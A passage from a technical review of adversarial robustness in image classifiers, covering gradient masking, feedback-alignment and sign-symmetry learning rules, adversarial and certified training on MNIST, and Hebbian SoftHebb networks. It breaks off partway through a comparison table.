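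Steps without a usable gradient have a similar effect. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, but occasionally changes it abruptly. In the original evaluation, an attack adapted to such inputs left accuracy at 50% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the true encoding on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but useful, and attacking with it cut accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to zero at 0.031.

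The designers' own results already gave reason to doubt their white-box attack. They had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under that attack, but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from another network. BPDA lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without the encoding.

A step with zero gradient does not prove masking, however. Rounding MNIST pixels to 0 or 1 makes the gradient zero, but it also erases most small changes to a digit. The test is whether an attack with a usable gradient still fails. *Keep It Real* (2025) found both outcomes among defences that compress a photograph before classifying it. Hyperprior resisted attacks through its own gradients but failed under BPDA and black-box attacks. CRDR stayed robust across the attacks, and its true gradients gave the strongest attack or came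 close. At the largest budget, 16/255, approximate gradients sometimes produced a stronger attack on CRDR than its true gradients did, so some masking remained.

Randomness can also mislead an attacker, because if a network makes random choices each time it runs, the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. One defence randomly switched off units, and its designers tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at every step and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Another defence randomly resized and padded photographs. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but the same kind of averaging cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

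Even AutoAttack can be too weak to test some defences. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) tested defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many steps. PGD with averaging succeeded more often against them than AutoAttack did. Some earlier evaluations of these defences had also computed gradients through an approximation of the cleaning process, and these gradients differed from the exact ones. Attacking a feedback-alignment network through its random matrices is the same kind of mistake, because the gradient again comes from a different computation from the one that labels the image.

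### Feedback alignment on colour images

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout released a software library, BioTorch, with five learning rules that change the feedback path. Besides feedback alignment, it includes direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error δ_N straight to every layer:

δₗ = φ′(aₗ) ⊙ (Bₗ δ_N)

The other three are sign-symmetry rules, whose feedback matrices keep the sign of each forward weight but not its size. In the uniform version, every entry has the same size. The other two use random sizes, which one version fixes at the start and the other redraws after each update. On MNIST, the sign-symmetry networks had test errors between 0.91% and 0.97%, practically the same as backpropagation's.

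The robustness tests used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network. FGSM, PGD and two variants of PGD barely lowered the accuracy of the networks trained with feedback alignment or direct feedback alignment, at perturbation budgets up to 0.1. The backpropagation and sign-symmetry networks lost much more accuracy. Among the sign-symmetry networks, those with random sizes in the feedback kept more accuracy than the one with uniform sizes, which the paper attributes to noisier gradients. Apparent robustness increased as the feedback moved further from the true weights, as expected if gradient masking was making the attacks fail.

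Under the gradient-free Square Attack, unlike under PGD, none of the alternative rules did better than backpropagation. Feedback alignment and the sign-symmetry rules held up better than backpropagation under another black-box attack, which changes between one and five pixels by any amount. However, these two tests used only 500 images, and changing a few pixels heavily is a different threat from changing all of them slightly. The rules may therefore differ somewhat in robustness, but by far less than they appeared to under PGD. The feedback-alignment network also had a clean accuracy of only about 70%, some 20 points below backpropagation.

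In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) deliberately used the missing gradient as a defence by placing an optical device inside a network for colour images. The device multiplies its input by a fixed random matrix whose entries nobody knows, so even an attacker with all the other weights has to approximate the gradient. Accuracy under PGD was 20 to 40 points higher than for an ordinary network.

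This protection lasts only while the matrix stays secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it. The optical matrix is easy to replace, but Cappelli and colleagues estimate that someone with direct access to the device could recover a large matrix to within 8% in about 19 hours. Their BPDA attack used an unrelated random matrix, so it does not show how well an attack using a recovered matrix would work.

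Hidden gradients do not explain all of the results. The strongest black-box attack fooled the ordinary network on every CIFAR-10 image, but it fooled a simulated version of the device, which first reduces its input to ones and zeros, on only 70%. Training with direct feedback alignment alone also made a network more resistant to transferred images. However, those images were made on a network trained with backpropagation, and the comparison was with a second network trained the same way. Perturbations tend to transfer best between similar networks, so the comparison favoured direct feedback alignment.

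### The sign-symmetry and mixed-rule claims of 2025

In *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) used sign-symmetry rules to fine-tune networks pretrained on photographs with backpropagation. Under FGSM and five-step PGD, these networks scored up to 71.88 percentage points higher than networks fine-tuned with backpropagation. The paper attributes this gap to approximate gradients obscuring the exact ones from the attacker, but an attacker with the weights can still compute the exact gradients.

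Two black-box attacks that use only the network's decisions showed no consistent advantage for the sign-symmetry rules. Under the Boundary Attack, two of the three rules raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 9.4% to 18.8%, but all three lowered the accuracy of VGG16, another convolutional network, from 21.9% to 15.6%. Even these differences may be mostly noise. Nearly all the accuracies in the paper's tables are multiples of 1/32, as if each came from a batch of 32 images, although the paper reports attacking 5,000 per dataset. If so, a single image changes the accuracy by about three percentage points. Berriche and colleagues call for attacks designed for such learning rules.

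In *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules*, Hamzaoui and Baghdadi (2025) use a search program to choose the architecture and each layer's learning rule, with BioTorch code for the feedback rules. They report that mixing rules improves both robustness and accuracy. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

| Network and learning rule | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.35 | Square, ε = 0.031 | Transfer, ε = 0.031 |
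|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, backpropagation | 92.0 | 0 | 51.6 | 44.7 |
| ResNet-56, feedback alignment | 65.8 | 63.3 | 34.6 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-56, uniform sign-symmetry | 91.6 | 0 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Searched architecture, mixed rules | 95.2 | 60.6 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

PGD with full access to the weights lowered the feedback-alignment network's accuracy by 2.5 points. Square Attack, which doesn't use the weights, lowered it by 31 points with less than a tenth of the budget, and transferred images lowered it by 41. The mixed-rule network shows the same pattern, but less strongly. Its PGD result is also hard to believe on its own, since Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

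The PGD attack was also weak because its ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by at most 0.078, which left most of the 0.35 budget to the random starting point. Even this attack reduced the accuracy of the sign-symmetry networks to zero, so feedback that keeps the signs of the weights was evidently accurate enough here to guide it. It is therefore doubtful that sign-symmetry offers much protection, even against attacks that use its own feedback.

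The mixed-rule network beat backpropagation by 7 and 9 points under the two black-box attacks, and masked gradients cannot explain that lead. But the learning rules may not explain it either, because the network has a different architecture from ResNet-56 and higher clean accuracy, and the robustness results include no backpropagation-trained network with its architecture.

### What to check in a robustness result

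For a network trained with an unusual learning rule, the most important check is whether the attack used the network's exact gradient. A tester can check this by changing one pixel slightly, running the network again, and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the pixel. The result should closely match the gradient's entry for that pixel. Checking a whole digit image takes 784 extra runs, one per pixel, which is quick for a small network. If the values don't match, a failed attack is little evidence of robustness until it is rerun with the correct gradient.

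The attack also has to run long enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the classifier misclassifies more images, and report that at least ten random starts work well. An attack with many steps should cause at least as many errors as FGSM, and its loss should improve on most steps. If the loss does not, the step size may be too large or the search may be stuck.

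A plot of accuracy against budget reveals other faults. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and an attack with no limit should succeed on every image, because it can turn the image into a different digit. When pixels range from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets an attack change every pixel to any value, yet Akrout's attacks on the feedback-alignment network still failed on about 97% of the images at that budget. For L2 changes, the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9, so an attack that typically needs more than that is not working properly.

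Attacks that do not need the target's gradient provide an independent test. Examples are Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and images transferred from an undefended network that is otherwise as similar as possible. All of them should do less damage than the white-box attack. The results are best compared image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues add a cruder test, which is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If random search finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is flawed. Finding none does not show that the gradient attack works, since gradient-free attacks often fail too, especially on networks that make random choices.

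Finally, evaluators have to design an attack for the particular defence, because standard attacks were built for standard networks. The attack may need to replace a rounding step with a smooth substitute, average over random choices, or use a loss that avoids saturated outputs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds that no single procedure yet covers every kind of system that people want to test. The same problem has appeared in privacy research, where *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple adaptive changes let attacks that reconstruct training data recover substantially more of it from defended models.

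Papers on new learning rules often omit many of these checks. Inoue and colleagues, for example, relied on FGSM and PGD to test robustness in 2026. Carlini and colleagues also warn that there are probably useless defences that would meet every item on their list, and that some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, did not meet them all.

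## What does training on attacked digits change?

Adversarial training uses ordinary backpropagation, but trains the network on images that an attack has just altered to fool it. In 2018, Schott and colleagues described it as the only defence researchers then considered effective, so it is the natural standard for judging any other training method.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

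min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the trainer's. For digits, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Take a batch of training digits and add a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to each pixel.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 to raise the loss on each digit.
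3. Compute the loss on the attacked digits, using their original labels.
4. Backpropagate that loss to the weights and shift them slightly to lower it.

Each update changes the weights, so the next batch needs new attacks. Restarting the attack within a step is unnecessary because each digit gets a new random starting point the next time it appears in training.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut by showing that, at the current weights, the worst-case loss has the same gradient as the loss with the worst perturbation held fixed. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but the loss of a ReLU network is not smooth, and PGD finds only a local maximum. The main evidence for the shortcut is therefore that the loss on attacked digits fell steadily during training.

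The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that could learn clean digits well gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. The researchers argue that training against PGD requires a more complicated boundary between classes, because the boundary must avoid a whole box of images around each digit.

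### Four years of attacks on one network

The paper's main digit network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 hidden units. Each convolutional layer is followed by pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. Accuracy on clean images is 98.8%, and the strongest attack in the paper, PGD with 20 restarts, reduced it to 89.3% at ε = 0.3. Attack images made for other networks did less damage, as expected, leaving accuracy at 95.4% or higher.

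The group then invited others to find better attacks on a second network of the same kind. *MNIST Challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) published the network's code but kept its weights secret until October 2017. The best transfer attack in that period reduced accuracy to 92.76%. Once the weights were public, the ranking of white-box attacks began with 100-step PGD with 50 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 89.62%. The lowest accuracy in the ranking reached 88.00% in August 2021. The organisers stopped taking entries in May 2022.

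So nearly four years of stronger attacks lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, whereas Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several other defences to zero. One entry suggests a little gradient masking, because the gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 88.25%, lower than PGD with 50 restarts did. PGD may have missed some adversarial images, but only a few.

The protection ends soon after perturbations exceed the size used in training. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, report that standard adversarial training gives 91% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3 but only 15% at 0.4. Training directly on larger perturbations does not help, because the loss stops falling above about ε = 0.35. They solved this by taking a network trained at 0.3 and training it for five more passes through the data at 0.4. The resulting network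 had 98% clean accuracy, 94% at ε = 0.3 and 90% at 0.4 under a 200-step PGD attack. Longer attacks did not lower the accuracy at 0.4.

At ε = 0.5, the same training method seemed to give 80% accuracy under attack, far above the limit of about 11% that applies when an attacker can turn every image grey. An attack with a thousand smaller steps reduced accuracy to 30%, and attacks that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to defeat the particular PGD attack used in training, much as FGSM-trained networks learn to defeat FGSM.

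Even the 90% at 0.4 may be too high, because changes within that budget can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues did this by hand to 88% of their test digits. If both rates hold for the same digits, then for at least 78% of them the network keeps the old label on an image that now shows a different digit.

### TRADES

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), separates being right from being stable. With f(x) for the network's output, its loss for one image is

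L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where x′ ranges over the images within the budget. The first term asks for the right label on the clean digit. The second penalises the largest change in output that an attack can cause, whatever the right label is. The attack begins with a tiny random change, because at the clean digit itself the two outputs are equal and the gradient is zero. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on stability.

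With ε = 0.3, TRADES reached 99.48% clean accuracy on MNIST and 96.07% under 40-step PGD, or 95.60% under 1,000 steps. Standard adversarial training scored 99.36% and 96.01% in the same comparison, so TRADES is barely better on digits, but on CIFAR-10 TRADES raised robust accuracy from 47.0% to 56.6%. The digit figures may be somewhat high, since the attacks apparently used one start per image, and restarts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by another 2.5 points.

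### Certified training

Certified training aims for what a failed attack cannot give, a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the label. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each pixel x with the range from x − ε to x + ε and works out the range of every unit in turn. A unit with weights wᵢ receives a sum between

Σ wᵢxᵢ − ε Σ|wᵢ|  and  Σ wᵢxᵢ + ε Σ|wᵢ|

The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of each range and passes the resulting ranges to the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the digit is certified. Training lowers the loss on these worst-case scores.

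The linear classifier from earlier has 784 weights of size 0.02 and a clean score of 1. At ε = 0.05, the score can fall by at most 0.78, so it stays positive and the label can't change. At ε = 0.1, it can fall by 1.57, so the label can't be proved safe. This bound is exact for a linear classifier but usually too pessimistic for a deep network, because it is calculated as if all the inputs to each layer could take their worst values at once. A digit without a certificate may therefore still be safe in a deep network.

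Certified accuracy, the share of digits that a network provably labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both, using AutoAttack for the upper bound. The gap between them can be small. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) took networks trained at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and tested them on 300 digits at the easier budget of 0.2. For a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with tighter linear bounds, the paper's new verifier certified 88.33% of the digits, and accuracy under PGD attack was 90.00%. For one trained with plain IBP, the figures were 83.33% and 86.00%.

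Those networks were used to compare verifiers, and better ones exist. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, found that the MNIST network most resistant to its attacks was one trained for certified robustness, with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' network must be less robust, since attacks have already reduced its accuracy to about 88%.

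Progress since then seems slow. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared IBP with newer related methods at ε = 0.3 and found that two of them, SABR and MTL-IBP, performed very similarly to plain IBP. It suggests that these methods are close to the limit of IBP-based training on MNIST. The best proven accuracy in 2026 is therefore probably still in the low to mid 90s.

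Certified figures need as much care as attack figures because they depend on the verifier. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a verifier based on linear programming certified 88% of digits at ε = 0.1 for a network trained with that kind of bound, but only 42% for a network trained with another kind. The low figure may be due more to the verifier's limits than to the network's weakness. Tighter verifiers can be very slow. One in the same study took about 35 minutes per wrong label, or more than five hours to rule out all nine for a single digit.

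Robustness figures also depend on the norm used to measure changes to the image. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) certifies about 95% of MNIST digits at a radius of 0.3 by limiting how fast the outputs can change. Such methods usually measure the radius in L2, where 0.3 is a tiny change, about 0.011 per pixel if spread evenly. If this one does, its 95% is a weaker result than 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3.

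### Why thresholds protect digits

Rounding pixels to 0 or 1 erases most small changes to a digit, because nearly all its pixels start close to one of those values. With a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.3, an attacker can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which lie mostly at the edges of strokes. At ε = 0.5, every pixel can cross the threshold, so rounding no longer protects the classifier.

When Mądry and colleagues inspected their trained network, they found something similar in its first layer. It used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter no longer looks for a local pattern. It computes

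ReLU(αx − β)

for each pixel separately, which is zero until the pixel reaches t = β/α and then rises in a straight line. A pixel below t − ε gives zero before and after any allowed change, so the attacker cannot use it at all. The rest of the network therefore sees three copies of the digit, cut off at different grey levels.

Training on attacked digits also made the second layer's weights sparser and gave them a wider range than in an ordinary network. It made the output layer's biases, the fixed amounts added to each label's score, very uneven. Two networks trained from different random weights developed similar patterns of bias, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and the network becomes more cautious about predicting them.

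Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test digit. Simple rounding is more successful because it blocks changes to both blank paper and ink. A ReLU filter blocks only changes to blank paper, so fading the ink still alters its output. The adversarially trained network's later layers presumably learned to handle these remaining changes, but the hand-built networks had no such training.

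*Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) found many thresholding filters in the first layers of other robust networks. Overall, though, the filters in those networks were more varied and less sparse than those in ordinary networks, so the extreme sparsity in this network may be a response to the nearly binary pixels of MNIST.

### Weak against changes it never saw

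Schott and colleagues argued that the network had overfitted to the L∞ norm. They attacked it with many methods and kept the smallest successful change for each digit. They also tested an ordinary convolutional network and a "binary" one that rounds each input pixel to 0 or 1. The L0 norm in the table is the number of pixels changed, by any amount. Each cell gives the median size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, then the accuracy at the stated budget.

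| Network | Clean | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L2, ε = 1.5 | L0, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Binary | 98.5% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |

The median change needed to fool the network trained on attacked digits is four times as large as for the ordinary network under L∞, but only slightly larger under L2. Under L0, it is less than half as large, and changing four pixels is enough to fool the network on a typical digit.

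The claim that adversarial training does little better than rounding is supported by the median perturbation needed to fool each network, but not by accuracy at ε = 0.3. The median is 0.34 for both networks, while at ε = 0.3 the adversarially trained network classifies 88% of digits correctly and the binary one 64%. Both results are correct because the trained network's accuracy stays high up to its training budget and then drops steeply, so testing at 0.3 shows it at its best.

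The thresholds may help explain why the binary network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under L2. An L2 attacker can concentrate the changes on a few pixels. Raising a blank pixel to a threshold of 0.5 takes a change of 0.5, so a budget of 1.5 allows nine such changes, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. Rounding then turns each change of 0.5 into a change of 1, which makes the attack stronger.

Thresholds can also make gradient attacks miss this weakness. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy for L2 changes as large as 4.5. In Schott and colleagues' tests, the L2 version of the basic iterative method also left accuracy high, at 88% for a budget of 1.5, but the gradient-free Boundary Attack cut it to 37%. A likely reason is that a blank pixel below every threshold has a gradient of zero, so a gradient attack can't detect that a larger change there would matter. The network's measured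 accuracy was thus fairly reliable under L∞ but misleading under L2. Shaeiri and colleagues' figure of about 60% for their 0.4 network at an L2 budget of 5 also comes from a gradient attack, PGD, and may be too high for the same reason.

Networks can be trained against L2 attacks instead. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports 88.59% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5 for a network trained this way. But the paper's ordinary network kept 56.42% accuracy under the same attack, while Schott and colleagues reduced their ordinary network's accuracy to 8%, so the attack behind the 88.59% was probably weak and that figure too high.

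Certificates do not rule out all adversarial examples, because each one covers only changes measured in the norm it is stated in. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested a digit network trained with interval bounds. At some training budgets the network resisted FGSM well, but a search guided by human judgements of similarity found images that people read correctly and the network did not.

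Schott and colleagues also objected that the smallest L2 changes that fooled the trained network were clearly visible but made little sense to people. Starting from random noise and following the gradient, they produced meaningless images that the network labelled "1" with more than 90% confidence. They proposed a classifier based on generated digits as an alternative.

### Do the gradients look like digits?

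Tsipras and colleagues came to a more favourable view of what adversarial training does to features. Their simplest case is a linear classifier that tells 5s from 7s. An L∞ attack lowers its score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. If cᵢ is the strength of the correlation between pixel i and the label, a weight on that pixel contributes on average

|wᵢ| (cᵢ − ε)

to the score for the right label under attack. Under attack, a pixel with a correlation below ε does more harm than good. In their experiment, ordinary training put weight even on very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a cut-off. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. In this case, at least, the choice of features was enough to provide the robustness.

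When the input gradients of convolutional networks at clean digits were plotted with positive values in one colour and negative values in another, they looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges and strokes of the digit for adversarially trained ones. PGD was also used to find the image with the highest loss within a large perturbation budget. For an ordinary network, this image looked like the original digit with noise, while for an adversarially trained network it often looked like a different digit.

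Shaeiri and colleagues saw the effect grow with the training budget. When computed on already attacked digits, the gradients of the network trained with a budget of 0.4 were more concentrated on the digit than those of the network trained with 0.3. PGD perturbations of size 0.45 were aimed at obscuring the digit for both networks, but they erased it more precisely for the 0.4 network.

These observations seem to contradict Schott and colleagues, who found the perturbations of an adversarially trained network meaningless. But the pictures show different things.

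| Source | Trained against | What the picture shows | Size of change | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | L∞ 0.3 or L2 1.5 | Input gradient | None | Edges and strokes |
| Tsipras and colleagues | L∞ 0.3 or L2 1.5 | Highest-loss image found by PGD | L∞ 0.3 or L2 4 | Often another digit |
| Shaeiri and colleagues | L∞ 0.4 | PGD perturbation | L∞ 0.45 | Erases the digit |
| Schott and colleagues | L∞ 0.3 | Image with the smallest L2 change found by any attack | Median L2 1.4 | Visible, little meaning |

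A search for the smallest change stops as soon as the label flips, so it finds the network's nearest weakness, which may be a few pixels crossing a threshold. A search for the highest-loss image continues well past that point. An L2 budget of 4 is also larger than 3.03, the smallest distance between two MNIST digits of different classes, so it is sometimes enough to turn one digit into another. The size of the budget is only part of the explanation, because the same budget produced noise on an ordinary network. Both observations can be true of one network, since its gradient may follow strokes while small, meaningless changes still fool it. Schott and colleagues' pictures are more relevant for judging how easily the network can be fooled.

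A recognisable perturbation does not prove that a network is robust either. Shaeiri and colleagues also got interpretable perturbations from their 0.5 network by following its gradient without taking the sign, but that same attack had cut the network's apparent 80% accuracy to between 14% and 20%.

Researchers judged all of this evidence on digits by looking at pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, notes the same reliance on visual judgment in work on robust networks generally and calls for a formal definition of alignment with human perception. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) instead measured how closely the input gradient resembles the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. The resemblance grew as networks became more robust, but on small ImageNet photographs it fell again, along with accuracy, in networks trained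 to be excessively robust.

### What it costs

On digits, the loss of clean accuracy is small and depends on the budget. Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network scored 99.31%. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was 99.36% at an L∞ budget of 0.1, 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3. Mixing clean digits into each batch at 0.3 raised clean accuracy to 99.17% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. With few training digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%.

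Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. In their mathematical example, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. Adding up the weak features gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them with a small shift. They prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy.

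Digits are probably not like this at ε = 0.3. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes leave room for a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and the TRADES network kept 99.48% clean accuracy. The loss of accuracy on MNIST more likely comes from the training procedure or the size of the network. Wen, Li and Jia (2020) studied colour images in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* and found that adversarial training makes a network's outputs change more slowly as the input changes in any direction. Its predictions become less confident, more images lie close to a decision boundary, and some end up on the wrong side.

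The bigger drawback is computing time. With 40 PGD steps, each update needs 41 gradient calculations instead of one. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, timed a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 1.2 hours for ordinary training, 9.1 hours with seven PGD steps and 2.9 hours with a single step from a random start. Against L2 attacks, the single-step network was slightly more accurate at small budgets and less accurate at large ones. Single-step training carries a risk on digits, though. Ding and colleagues' network, which did so much worse under the Carlini-Wagner attack than under PGD, was also trained this way.

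## Are networks trained by Hebbian rules harder to fool?

Several studies report that networks trained by Hebbian rules resist attacks better than networks trained by backpropagation, even though, unlike adversarially trained networks, they never see an attacked digit during training. *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues, 2021) reports the most striking result on MNIST. Attacks needed a perturbation budget four times as large to halve the accuracy of its Hebbian network as to halve that of a backpropagation network.

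### How a Hebbian layer learns

In its simplest form, Hebbian learning adds ηyx to a unit's weights, where x is the image, y is the unit's output and η sets the size of the update. If a unit tends to be active when a certain pixel has ink, its weight for that pixel grows. Under this rule, the weights grow without limit, and nothing stops every unit from learning the same pattern.

SoftHebb solves both problems. It divides each image by its Euclidean length, so that faint and bold digits count equally, and then computes for each hidden unit k:

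uₖ = wₖ · x

yₖ = b^(uₖ) / Σₗ b^(uₗ)

Δwₖ = η yₖ (x − uₖwₖ)

These formulas leave out a bias that tracks how often each unit wins. The match uₖ is large when the image has ink where the unit has large weights. The outputs yₖ must add up to 1, so one unit's output can rise only if others fall. This is a soft form of winner-take-all competition. In the hard form, which corresponds to an infinitely large base b, the best-matching unit outputs 1 and all the others output 0. The last formula moves each unit's weights towards the image in proportion to its output, and the subtracted term keeps the length of its weight vector close to 1.

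Take an "image" of two pixels, (0.8, 0.6), and two units, A with weights (1, 0) and B with weights (0, 1). Their matches are 0.8 and 0.6. With b = 1,000, the value that worked best on MNIST, the outputs are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With η = 0.1, the updates are:

A: 0.1 × 0.8 × [(0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0)] = (0, 0.048)

B: 0.1 × 0.2 × [(0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1)] = (0.016, 0)

A's match with this image rises from 0.80 to 0.83, while B's rises from 0.60 to 0.61, so A will win by a wider margin the next time a similar image appears.

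Over many images, a unit's weights settle when its updates cancel out on average. This happens when the weights point in the same direction as the average of the images, with each image weighted by the unit's output. Suppose unit A wins (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28) equally often and responds to nothing else. The average of these images is (0.88, 0.44), so A's weights settle at (0.89, 0.45), which has the same direction but length 1. A unit that mostly wins 4s therefore ends up with weights that look like a blurred 4. With 2,000 units for ten digits, different units can specialise in different ways of writing a 4.

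Moraitis and colleagues prove that the weights settle at these averages if the images fall into groups that overlap little, which is only roughly true of handwritten digits. The rule uses no labels and no error signal from later layers.

### SoftHebb under attack

Moraitis and colleagues trained 2,000 hidden units for 100 passes through the MNIST training images. They then froze the units and used labels to train a linear readout, which turns the units' outputs into scores for the ten digits. Clean accuracy was 97.80%, compared with 98.65% for a backpropagation network with 2,000 ReLU units.

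Under PGD attacks with 200 steps and five random restarts, the backpropagation network's accuracy fell to about 50% at ε = 16/255 (0.063). SoftHebb's accuracy under the same attacks fell that far only at about 64/255 (0.25), by which point the backpropagation network's accuracy was zero.

The paper does not name the norm, but it is probably L∞. The step size was one thirtieth of ε, the ratio Mądry and colleagues used for L∞ attacks, and the ordinary networks described earlier also lost about half their accuracy at L∞ budgets of roughly 0.05 or a little more. If the norm is L∞, SoftHebb is much less robust than an adversarially trained network, which keeps about 88% accuracy at 0.3. The result is interesting because SoftHebb had no training against attacks.

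SoftHebb was also much more robust to random Gaussian noise. Adding noise requires no gradient, so gradient masking can't explain this difference, although noise is a much easier test than an attack.

### Do successful attacks draw a different digit?

The perturbations that fooled SoftHebb also looked different. In the paper's example, SoftHebb classified a 4 as a 0 only after PGD had changed the image into something like a real 0. The 4 that fooled the backpropagation network still looked like a 4, even at a perturbation size of 64/255. Moraitis and colleagues call SoftHebb's behaviour deflection, a term from earlier work on defences. A network deflects an attack if a person would give the altered image the same new label as the network does.

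The learning rule makes this plausible. If we ignore the division by the image's length, SoftHebb's input gradient is

∇ₓL = ln b · Σₖ yₖ (gₖ − ḡ) wₖ

Here gₖ is how fast the loss rises with unit k's output, and ḡ is the average of these values weighted by yₖ. Units that barely respond to the image contribute almost nothing to the sum. The gradient adds the weights of the remaining units that favour other digits and subtracts the weights of those that favour the right one. Since the weights look like blurred digits, the gradient at a 4 may look like a faint 0 with a faint 4 subtracted, and an attack that follows it would fade the 4 and draw in a 0.

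However, the evidence for deflection consists of example images, and the paper reports no test in which people labelled the attacked digits. Tramèr and colleagues ran such a test, and changes made by hand at ε = 0.3 turned only 26% of digits into a different digit. SoftHebb mislabels about half of the test digits at the smaller budget of 0.25. Unless PGD is much better than people at redrawing digits, probably no more than about half of SoftHebb's errors at that budget are deflections. The others would be ordinary adversarial examples or images that people find ambiguous.

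### What the control experiments rule out

Moraitis and colleagues tested two other explanations for SoftHebb's robustness. The first is that any features learned without labels would be equally robust. To test this, they compared SoftHebb with K-means, which sorts images into groups and stores the average of each group, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the images vary most. Each method supplied 100 features to a readout trained with labels. The second explanation is that the robustness comes from the softmax, the competition step that makes the outputs add up to 1. To test this, they used backpropagation to train a network of the same size as the main SoftHebb network, with a softmax in its hidden layer.

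| Hidden features | Units | Hidden activation | Clean accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | 100 | Softmax | 91.06% |
| K-means | 100 | ReLU | 90.61% |
| PCA | 100 | ReLU | 82.74% |
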